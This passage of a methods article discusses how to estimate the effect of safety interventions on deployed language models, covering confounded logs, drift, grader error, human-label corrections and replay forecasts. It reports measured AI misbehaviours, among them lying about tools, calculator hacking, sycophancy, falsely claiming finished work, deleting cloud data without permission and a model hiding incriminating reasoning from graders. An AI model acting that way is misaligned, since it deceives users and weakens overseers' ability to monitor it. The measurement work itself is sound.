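The unadjusted estimate overstated the peer effect by 320%, presumably in large part because friends tend to like the same things even without influencing each other. Adjusting for demographic variables barely reduced this bias. Adjusting for a measure of past behaviour closely related to the behaviour under study removed 91% of it, leaving an overstatement of about 29%. Adding more than 3,700 measures of past behaviour removed over 97% of the bias, leaving an overstatement of less than 10%, and the resulting estimate was statistically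 indistinguishable from the experimental one.

The failure of Gordon and colleagues' study is more likely due to how assignment worked than to a lack of features. They had more features than the study that succeeded, and they also had past behaviour, including earlier responses to the same advertiser. Shared tastes are fairly stable, so a long record of past behaviour reveals them. The outcome of an ad auction depends on what a user is doing now and which other advertisers are bidding, and last month's record predicts neither well. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither study tested it.

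The contrast suggests that a developer should check how models were assigned in its log. If users choose their model out of habit, their past choices and topics may provide most of the information needed to adjust for that choice. If a router responds to the current message, the assignment is more like the auction, and the log needs to include the information the router used at that moment.

Gordon and colleagues cite a similar view from Hoban and Arora (2018), who argue that the targeting algorithm's outputs, such as its predicted probability of a purchase, are valuable covariates. Gordon and colleagues also describe a method by Tunuguntla (2021) that estimates the effect of the advertiser's bid instead of the effect of seeing the ad. Its estimate matched the result of a randomised experiment, but the method needed detailed records of every bid request, and Tunuguntla had to build a bidding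 system to get them. Gordon and colleagues doubt that large platforms will find it worthwhile to store such data, and conclude that randomised experiments will remain necessary.

Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points. Logging the decision is much easier for a router that chooses between two models.

The outcomes also differ, which makes the advertising results a pessimistic guide. A user's income or intention to buy can lead to a purchase whether or not the user sees an ad, but a grade based only on the conversation can't depend on traits that don't show in the text. The advertising results are more relevant when the grade is a user's rating or complaint.

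## What records of deployed models show

Several developers have published misbehaviour rates from their own traffic. Most compare rates across periods, because a new release usually replaces the old model for all users at once. This comparison is fair only if the rate would have stayed the same without the new release.

### Drift within and between deployments

The best evidence on how stable these rates are comes from Williams and colleagues, who applied the same graders to ChatGPT traffic from four successive models. The table gives some of their rates per 100,000 responses.

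| Behaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

A safeguard against hateful content would seem to have cut such content by 53% if it had been introduced with GPT-5.2, but to have more than doubled it if it had been introduced with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4. The models may really have differed this much, but the rates of hateful content also depend on what users were asking for at the time.

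Williams and colleagues compared weeks within each deployment to see how much the rates move while the model stays the same. They left out GPT-5.4, whose sample covers only two weeks. Across categories, the median variation within a deployment was greater than the median change between deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were greater, so the largest shifts tended to come with a new model.

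Besides changes in users, some of the variation within a deployment may come from the system-prompt updates that Williams and colleagues warn about, and some must be chance. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations from 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if spread evenly. At 11.4 per 100,000, that is one or two hateful responses a week, and a weekly rate based on so few cases can easily double or drop to zero by chance.

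Standard errors understate the uncertainty in a before-and-after comparison because they leave out drift. They measure sampling error, which shrinks as the log grows, but drift affects all the conversations in a period together, so logging more of them doesn't reduce it. Suppose a behaviour's underlying rate varies independently from month to month, for reasons unrelated to the model, with a standard deviation of 20% of its average. The difference between two months then has a standard deviation of about 28% of that average, even if the developer grades every conversation. Drift could easily produce a 30% fall after a release, but is unlikely to produce an 80% fall.

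A developer can measure the drift in its own logs by calculating the same before-and-after change around dates when it released nothing. If there is a fall at a quarter of those dates as large as the one after the release, the release may not have caused the later fall.

Companies that build on another firm's model also face the problem that the model can change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored the probabilities that hosted models assign to tokens, and detected one change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure between June and December 2025 and three in a DeepSeek model hosted by Fireworks. Some such changes are harmless (one was probably a superficial change to how the model splits text into tokens), but a company that logs only the model's name can't tell whether its baseline data came from the same system throughout.

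### Changes that coincide with a release

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that have "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant could distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their decisions. The researchers classified over 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period. It rose sharply around June 2025, which appeared to correlate with the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

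A shift towards more personal conversations can't account for the whole increase, because the rates also rose within high-risk topics. Those topics did become more common in the rated conversations, though, and such a shift can raise the overall rate with no change in the model. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software. If 5% of all traffic moved from software to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points.

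The researchers still don't attribute the rise to any single cause. The rise took several months, whereas a new model's direct effect should appear at once. Users also showed more signs of vulnerability, perhaps because they had become more comfortable disclosing their troubles. An analyst can't simply adjust for this increase, since a warmer model may encourage people to disclose more.

The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed too. Suppose 10,000 rated conversations include 5,000 complaints about plain errors and 300 worrying exchanges. If a better model halves those complaints, 7,500 rated conversations remain, and the share of worrying exchanges rises from 3% to 4% although their number hasn't changed.

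A randomised experiment that spanned a model upgrade shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a planning step in a Google tool that turns written requests into interface designs. For most of the 54-day experiment, 10% of users got the planning step and another 10% served as controls. Midway through, the platform replaced the model that generates the designs.

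In the control group, which never had the planning step, the rate of server exceptions (software failures) fell from 1.303% before the upgrade to 0.328% after it. The researchers don't attribute this drop to the upgrade, because traffic and seasonality also changed, and they conclude that a concurrent control group is essential.

The planning step raised the exception rate by about 0.05 percentage points in each period, though only the later increase was statistically significant. If the company had given the planning step to everyone on the day of the upgrade, the exception rate would have fallen from 1.303% to about 0.38%. Anyone comparing the rates before and after would have concluded that the step reduced exceptions by 71%, when it had made them more common. The same mistake could happen with a safety intervention released together with a new model.

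### Comparing users of the same version

Companies often don't want to keep a control group on an old model. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, describes an alternative developed at Google. It relies on the fact that a release improves some tasks more than others, so two people using the same version experience different quality. The method has four steps:

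1. Record the share of each user's activity that goes to each category of task during an initial period, and keep these shares fixed from then on.
2. Multiply each share by the version's quality score for that category, and add up the results. For user i in week t, this gives Q = Σ wᵢ꜀ × q꜀, where wᵢ꜀ is the share for category c and q꜀ is the score of the version deployed that week.
3. Subtract the average Q among all users of that version.
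4. Estimate how engagement varies with the result, controlling for the version, the week, the type of subscription and the user's initial engagement.

The third step and the version controls remove anything that affects all users of a version equally, such as publicity around the launch. Fixing the shares matters because people may move towards the tasks that a release improves, and current shares would then reflect the release's effect as well as the user's habits.

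Tribbia tested the method only on synthetic data, with 100,000 simulated users and three versions. The true effect on active days was 1.0, and the method estimated 0.87. Using current shares instead of fixed ones gave 0.62, and leaving out the version controls gave 0.63. The 0.87 estimate was low because a few weeks of activity measure someone's habits imperfectly. Dividing it by the correlation between early and later shares, 0.861, raised it to about 1.02.

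That correction can make estimates worse on real data. It moved the estimated effect on session length from 0.396 to 0.459, when the true effect was 0.4, and the estimated effect on the risk of leaving from −0.82 to −0.95, when the true effect was −0.6. Tribbia therefore advises against applying it to every outcome.

The main assumption is that, among users of the same version with the same recorded traits, the mix of tasks is unrelated to anything else that influences engagement. This would be false if, for example, programmers' use of the product was already growing faster than novelists'. One of the paper's checks shuffles the quality scores among users and finds no effect, as it should. But the check would find no effect even if programmers and novelists differed in some unrecorded way, because shuffling also breaks the link between that difference and the scores.

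A simplified version, which compares changes over time, shows how the idea could be useful for safety. Suppose the misbehaviour rates are those in the routing example, but everyone moves from the baseline to the safety-trained model on the same day. One user's prompts are 40% sensitive, and another's are all ordinary. The first user's expected misbehaviour rate falls from 2.06% to 0.83%, and the second's from 0.10% to 0.05%. The first fall is 1.18 percentage points larger. Dividing this difference by 0.4, the first user's share of sensitive prompts, gives 2.95 points, which is the difference between the 3-point benefit on sensitive prompts and the 0.05-point benefit on ordinary ones.

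If a change of grader on the same day had added the same number of points to both users' rates, it would have cancelled out, but so would any benefit that the safety training brought to all prompts equally. The method can therefore show that a release helped more on the prompts it was meant for, but it can't give the average effect. It also works only if the sensitive prompts stay much the same, which they may not if a news story changes what distressed people write about.

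### What developers' reported reductions compare

The best-known production figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced an update to GPT-5. The post makes three comparisons for each kind of conversation. The table gives each as a reduction in undesired responses.

| Conversations about | Production traffic, against GPT-5 of 15 August | Automated test, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
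|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The last two columns come from deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI says in an addendum to its GPT-5 system card that error rates on such tests don't represent average production traffic. The first column is closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is a before-and-after comparison.

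Over the same weeks, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI had justified the rerouting with its own tests, in which reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The October post gives no separate figure for the rerouting's effect in production, and it links the 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm to the additional safeguards and the improved model together. Rerouting may also have changed the mix of conversations GPT-5 handled, by sending it users who had chosen another model. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI made the conversations from the two periods comparable.

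Relevant conversations are difficult to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a million random messages would contain about 100 such messages. The company therefore uses a detection system and accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases.

The undesired rate, measured as a share of flagged conversations, depends on how sensitive the detector is. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are real emergencies, and the model handles 50 of the emergencies badly and every other conversation well. The undesired rate is 5%. If a more sensitive setting flags 2,000 conversations, including the same 500 emergencies, the rate falls to 2.5% with no change in the model. OpenAI warns that its measurement tools evolve and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

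Despite these problems, ordinary drift is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because Williams and colleagues recorded no fall as large as 65% across nine kinds of disallowed content and three changes of model. But the figures reflect everything that changed between August and October, so they don't isolate the effect of the new training.

More recent figures from OpenAI come from test conversations that it designed to emulate high-risk situations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These figures also use a different scale from the earlier ones. If 39% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 60% to 83% safe, which would cut unsafe responses by more than half.

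Anthropic's results show how much the choice of conversations matters even when the two models stay the same. In three tests about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the older Opus 4.1:

| Test | Inappropriate responses, Opus 4.1 | Inappropriate responses, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Conversations of several turns | 44% | 14% |
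| Continuing real conversations from older models | 64% | 9% |

The improvement is 1.4 points in the first of the three tests and 55 in the last. Anthropic says the last test measures whether a model can recover from an older model's mistakes, not how it behaves from the start of a chat. It also ran the tests without the system prompt Claude has on the company's website, so none of the three differences estimates the average effect on deployed traffic.

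Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that, in ordinary traffic, Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree with or praise the user) in 9% of conversations that sought guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then used the patterns it found to create training data, and reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. That comparison used conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic, so it doesn't show that the rate in ordinary traffic fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic adds that many things change between model generations, and that without a counterfactual it can't say how much the new training data contributed.

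### How many conversations a rare harm requires

Even with a perfect control group, a developer needs an enormous log to detect changes in rare behaviours. Let p₀ and p₁ be the misbehaviour rates of the baseline and the safety-trained model. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)²

conversations. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance (the power). For a fall from 10 to 5 per 100,000, n is about 470,000. The whole comparison then rests on roughly 47 bad responses from one model and 24 from the other.

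| Baseline rate | To detect a 50% fall | To detect a 20% fall | To detect a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per 100,000 | 47,000 | 350,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10 per 100,000 | 470,000 | 3.5 million | 15 million |
| 1 per 100,000 | 4.7 million | 35 million | 150 million |

Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier deployments. Two samples of that size give about a 45% chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per 100,000, and the chance reaches 80% only if the rate falls to about 3. The self-harm rate in their data fell from 5.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 3.7 with GPT-5.4. Although the GPT-5.4 sample had about 700,000 conversations, this difference is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

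These calculations give every conversation the same weight. Adjusting for non-random assignment makes the weights unequal, which usually increases the number required. A common rule of thumb, Kish's effective sample size, is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the routing example, it implies that the baseline's 74,000 weighted responses are worth about 35,000 unweighted ones, so the developer would need 2.1 times as many. That is too optimistic, because the rule ignores the fact that the heavily weighted sensitive responses also produce most of the baseline's misbehaviour. The true factor is nearly 7. For a rare harm with the same pattern, the baseline would need over three million conversations to match the precision of an unweighted 470,000. (The safety-trained model saw plenty of sensitive prompts, so its estimate suffers no such loss.)

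The formula also treats conversations as independent. A few persistent users can account for many of the cases, and the log then contains less information than the same number of independent conversations would. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic filtered a million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000.

Grading millions of conversations with a large model is expensive, so developers often screen them first. *Who's in Charge?* used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations, and kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs of what the researchers were looking for. When comparing two models, it is safer to screen using only the user's messages and what came before the response, because a screen that also uses the response may discard one model's bad answers more often than the other's.

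### When the grader errs more on one model

The same problem affects the final grade. Recall is the share of bad responses that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship, which in these terms is

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

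Suppose the grader in the routing example has 90% recall on both models, but a false-positive rate of 0.5% on the baseline and 1.5% on the safety-trained model. Suppose also that each model answers the full mix of prompts, so the assignment problem doesn't arise.

| | Baseline | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|
| True misbehaviour rate | 1.08% | 0.44% |
| Correctly flagged | 0.97% | 0.40% |
| Wrongly flagged | 0.49% | 1.49% |
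| Measured rate | 1.47% | 1.89% |

The intervention lowers misbehaviour by 0.64 points, but the grades show an increase of 0.42. Nearly four fifths of the safety-trained model's flagged responses are acceptable. A false-positive rate of about 1.1% on that model would be enough to hide the entire benefit. Covariate balancing cannot correct this grading error, because it would occur even if the prompts had been assigned at random.

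Unequal recall can make an intervention appear to help when it didn't. If safety training made bad responses subtler but no rarer, and the grader's recall fell from 90% to 45%, the grader would catch half as many of them.

Changing the grader between two periods can have a similar effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in language models used to score essays, and all five changed how severely the model scored. A developer that updates its grader should regrade the old log with the new version before comparing rates. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their grading procedure fixed, but a fixed grader can still make different errors on different models.

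### Correcting the rates with human labels

If people label a sample of responses, the developer can estimate the grader's errors and undo them. Solving the relationship above for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, first published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Using each model's own error rates, the correction returns exactly 1.08% for the baseline and 0.44% for the safety-trained model. If the developer instead pools the human labels from both models and uses the average false-positive rate of 1% for each, the corrected rates are 0.52% for the baseline and 1.00% for the safety-trained model, and the estimated effect still has the wrong sign.

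Two models can share labels only if the grader has the same error rates on both, a condition that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. Safety training changes how a model writes about the topics the grader checks for, so the developer shouldn't assume judge invariance and should draw a separate sample for each model.

The same paper considers another correction, PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. Its simplest version takes the grader's rate on the whole log and adds the average difference between the human label and the grader's verdict in the labelled sample. This sample must consist of responses from the model under evaluation, so labels can't be shared between models.

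Either correction needs many labels when misbehaviour is rare. With 1,000 randomly chosen responses from each model, the corrected effect in the example would have a standard error of about half a point, nearly as large as the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take more than 20,000 labels per model. Small samples can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to a grader that checks whether recommended films exist in a catalogue. Only three human labels were available to estimate one of the grader's error rates, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

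Choosing which responses to label makes labelling much more efficient. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes allocating labels adaptively to shorten the confidence interval. A simple approach for rare behaviours is to concentrate on the flagged responses. If people check 500 flagged responses from each model in the example, they will confirm about 66% of the baseline's and 21% of the safety-trained model's. Multiplying these shares by the measured rates gives 0.97% and 0.40%, a benefit of 0.58 points, with a standard error of about 0.05 points from the labelling.

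This leaves out the bad responses that the grader missed. They would cancel the benefit if the grader's recall were about 37% on the safety-trained model but still 90% on the baseline. Recall can be that low in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for transaction agents in production that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a grader is almost no evidence of the true rate. The developer therefore also needs labels for some unflagged responses, preferably to sensitive prompts, where missed cases are most likely.

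Labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict or the name of the model. In the film study, the form displayed the verdict, which may have biased the labels towards it. Even careful labellers sometimes disagree. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so a corrected rate depends partly on whose judgement the developer uses as the standard.

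## Replaying prompts and randomising part of the traffic

All the methods so far estimate a response that the log doesn't contain. With a language model, the developer can often generate that response instead, by keeping a logged conversation up to the user's message and having the other model write the next response. This is called replay, and it requires only that the developer still has both models and the full input that the first one received.

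### Generating the missing response

Replay makes overlap in the log unnecessary. Suppose again that the router sent every sensitive prompt to the safety-trained model, so the log only narrows the average effect to between +0.36 and −19.64 percentage points. The developer replays 2,000 of those prompts with the baseline and finds 100 bad responses. This puts the baseline's rate of bad responses on sensitive prompts, which was missing from the log, at about 5%. The average effect is then −0.64 points, with a standard error of about 0.10.

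Replaying prompts also removes confounding, provided the grader sees only the text. The developer decides which model answers a replayed prompt, so the user's hidden traits can't influence the choice.

Replay can even measure the effect on a single prompt, which is impossible with a log that holds one response to each. If both models answer prompt x k times, the estimate is

effect on x = (bad responses from the safety-trained model − bad responses from the baseline) / k

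As k grows, this converges on the difference between the two models' probabilities of misbehaving on that exact prompt. In an earlier version of the routing example, the intervention raised the misbehaviour rate on oddly phrased sensitive prompts from 5% to 11%, and the log's "sensitive" label hid the increase. About 350 responses from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting that increase on one such prompt.

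Repeated sampling is practical only for risky prompts. If the two models' probabilities were 10 and 5 in 100,000, a single prompt would need about 470,000 responses from each model to detect the difference. For estimating the average effect, new prompts are a better use of the same budget because they also add information about how the effect varies across prompts, while repeats only reduce the randomness in one prompt's grade.

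### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most thorough test of replay is the work by Williams and colleagues, who call their version deployment simulation. They use it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave before OpenAI releases it:

1. Sample user turns at random from the current model's recent traffic, and delete everything after the user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
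3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions and calculate the rate of each behaviour.
5. After the release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare.

For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours by replaying prompts from GPT-5.2's traffic. They fixed these forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier releases. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, as rates per 100,000 responses.

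| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median replay forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted almost the whole increase. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

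Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts, one of which uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, a set of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the test in 7 (54%). Three of the test's six errors were ties on extremism, where it found no unsafe responses from any model. Without those three cases, replay would be correct in 9 out of 10 and the test in 7.

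The other simple forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, and replay did not beat it overall. Replay was closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most for safety, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much.

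These tests all concern the rate for one model, but measuring an intervention requires the difference between two. The developer can replay the same prompts through both models so that some errors cancel. If replay reproduced only half of the real misbehaviour from each model, the routing example's rates of 1.08% and 0.44% would appear as 0.54% and 0.22%. The estimated relative reduction of 59% would still be right, but the estimated absolute benefit would fall from 0.64 points to 0.32. If replay halved only the baseline's rate, the estimated benefit would fall to 0.10 points.

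OpenAI has since used this kind of comparison in its system card for GPT-5.6. It compares replayed responses from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and predicts that Sol will misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often. OpenAI tests each behaviour at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so on average one in ten unchanged behaviours would appear to change.

### Errors from the environment and from the prefixes

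A rate estimated by replay can be wrong because the replay setup differs from production, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separate these two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes (conversations up to the replayed turn) from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's.

**Environment error** is the difference between GPT-5.4's replayed responses to its own prefixes and its responses in production. The model and conversations are the same, so the difference must come from the setup or from chance.

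**Prefix error** is the difference between GPT-5.4's replayed responses to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations and its replayed responses to prefixes from its own. The model and setup are the same in both cases, and only the conversations differ.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated the replayed responses differently from the production system, a difference they have since corrected. The GPT-5.6 system card still reports a median environment error of a factor of 1.5 for GPT-5.5. Some of these errors are small enough to be due to chance, but several are too large.

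If a developer wants to evaluate an intervention on traffic already in the log, the conversations are the right ones by definition, so only the environment error remains. The developer can measure it by replaying each model on prompts that it answered in production and comparing the resulting misbehaviour rate with the logged one. If the rates match for the baseline but not for the safety-trained model, the comparison between the two models isn't yet trustworthy.

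One possible environment error is that a model recognises a test and behaves better. This seems to be a minor problem with replay. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task, and the files may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

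To test this, they replayed some of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and asked a model to pick the real session from each real–replayed pair. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the replayed session 50% of the time. This model chose it 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no such aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

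The GPT-5.6 card also describes a useful check of a replay prediction against real use. Replays of internal coding sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use then found increases of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, as they did for GPT-5.6, they may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, and the true improvement would be smaller.

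### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside researchers can't replay private logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three GPT-5 models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

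Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 behaviours. Within each behaviour, they ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their production rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, so WildChat captures real differences between models, not just that some behaviours are always more common than others. Its forecasts of individual rates are rough, and a margin that covers 95% of them must allow for errors of about 11 times in either direction.

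Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average forecast error for misaligned behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it made forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty about three times worse.

WildChat is much weaker for agentic use, where the model works through a task with tools. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected to agentic use, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and few resemble a long coding session.

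Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. The correlation was 0.97. Behaviour in ordinary chats may therefore indicate how models behave in high-stakes ones, but Sheahan and Carroll warn that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common failures such as poor instruction-following.

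An outside evaluator could replay the same WildChat prompts through a safety-trained model and its baseline, if the company offers access to both. WildChat is large enough to detect a fall in the behaviour's rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000. The replay would estimate the average effect across WildChat's conversations, which include less agentic work than today's traffic and possibly fewer of the sensitive conversations that people prefer not to share.

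### Outcomes that depend on the user

An automated grader can score a replayed response immediately. But no user reads that response, so replay can't measure outcomes that depend on a user's reaction, such as a rating, a complaint or a cry for help in the next message.

Jin and Syrgkanis show how a small randomised experiment fills this gap. Their causal graph has five variables: the logged context X, the user's hidden state U, the choice of model A, the response M and the outcome Y. As before, U confounds the comparison of models in the log. They assume that the user's hidden state can't affect the response once we know the context and the model, and that the model can affect the outcome only through its response. A user who rates a response lower because of the model's name would violate the second assumption.

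They make five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. Replay generates responses with the same probabilities as the deployed model, and every response it might generate could also have occurred in the experiment.
3. The same response, in the same context and to the same kind of user, has the same distribution of outcomes in the log, in the experiment and after a real change of model.
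4. Given the context and the model, the response doesn't depend on the user's hidden state.
5. The prompts in the experiment come from the population that the developer cares about.

Let r*(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when a user with context x receives response m. The theorem says that the expected outcome if model a answered context x is

q(x, a) = average of r*(x, M) over responses M replayed from model a

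Averaging q(x, a) over all contexts gives the model's overall value, and the difference between two models' values is the average effect.

The proof depends on which users read each response. In the log, users choose their model, so those who read a cautious response may be unusual. In the experiment, random assignment removes the link between the user's state and the model, and assumption 4 rules out any other link between that state and the response. The readers of any response in context x are therefore a representative sample of all users with that context, so r* is an unbiased scoring rule. Assumption 3 allows the developer to apply r* after a change of model, and replay supplies the right mix of responses to score.

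Suppose half of all users are strict and complain about 20% of responses, while the other half complain about 5%, regardless of what the responses say. Strict users make up 80% of those who choose the safety-trained model and 20% of those who choose the baseline. In the log, users complain about 17% of the safety-trained model's responses and 8% of the baseline's. Scoring replayed responses by the log's complaint rates would reproduce this false difference. In a randomised experiment, users would complain about 12.5% of each model's responses.

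The experiment randomises over the same models and its raw averages are unbiased, so it can identify the effect without the log or replay. The log serves only to reduce estimation error. Replay improves precision because a user's score for one model's response also helps to predict the score for a similar response from another model, and replay can supply such responses for many contexts that the experiment never included.

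If the grade depends only on the conversation, the developer can skip the experiment too, because the grader itself is the scoring rule and replay is enough to estimate the effect on single responses.

### When the log helps a small experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of combining the sources. Their first benchmark on real tasks uses 48 difficult news articles, each summarised by 20 systems. A language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user weighted these qualities differently. Jin and Syrgkanis then simulated a confounded log and a randomised experiment from the stored summaries.

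They measured regret, the average loss from using the system a method recommends for an article instead of the best system. The table shows how much each method's regret exceeded that of the best method, averaged over 48 combinations of data size, confounding and scoring rule.

| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (CVCI) | Fits the scoring rule jointly with the experiment | Also sets the log's weight | 4.8% |
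| Log only | Fits the scoring rule | None | 7.9% |
| Grounded | Provides a first estimate | Corrects it | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | None | Fits the scoring rule | 8.8% |
| Pooled residual | Provides a first estimate and helps to correct it | Corrects it and sets the log's weight | 24.0% |
| Learned representation | Provides features | Fits the scoring rule on those features | 77.6% |

The log helped most when the experiment was tiny. With 2,000 log rows and the simpler of two scoring rules, the pooled method had a regret of 0.0128. The experiment alone did worse with 20 randomised labels (0.0170) but better with 200 (0.0121). With 20,000 log rows, the pooled method had a regret of 0.0120, and the experiment alone again did worse with 20 labels (0.0140) but better with 200 (0.0118).

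The advantage at 20 labels isn't firmly established. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its regret should have been similar in both sets of runs, but with 20 labels it was 0.0170 in one and 0.0140 in the other. That difference is presumably noise, and it is about as large as the advantage. In a separate comparison with 20 labels and 20,000 log rows, the experiment-only method had the lowest regret at four of six levels of confounding.

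Regret also isn't the quantity a developer needs to measure an intervention. When Jin and Syrgkanis checked the estimated average value of each system, on a scale from 0 to 1, the ranking of the methods changed completely. The learned representation, which had by far the worst regret, had the smallest typical error (0.020). The error was 0.048 for the log alone and 0.084 for the experiment alone.

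Even 0.020 is 2 percentage points, three times the effect in the routing example. But these experiments spread between 100 and 800 labels over 20 systems. A developer who split the same number of labels between two models would have ten times as many for each.

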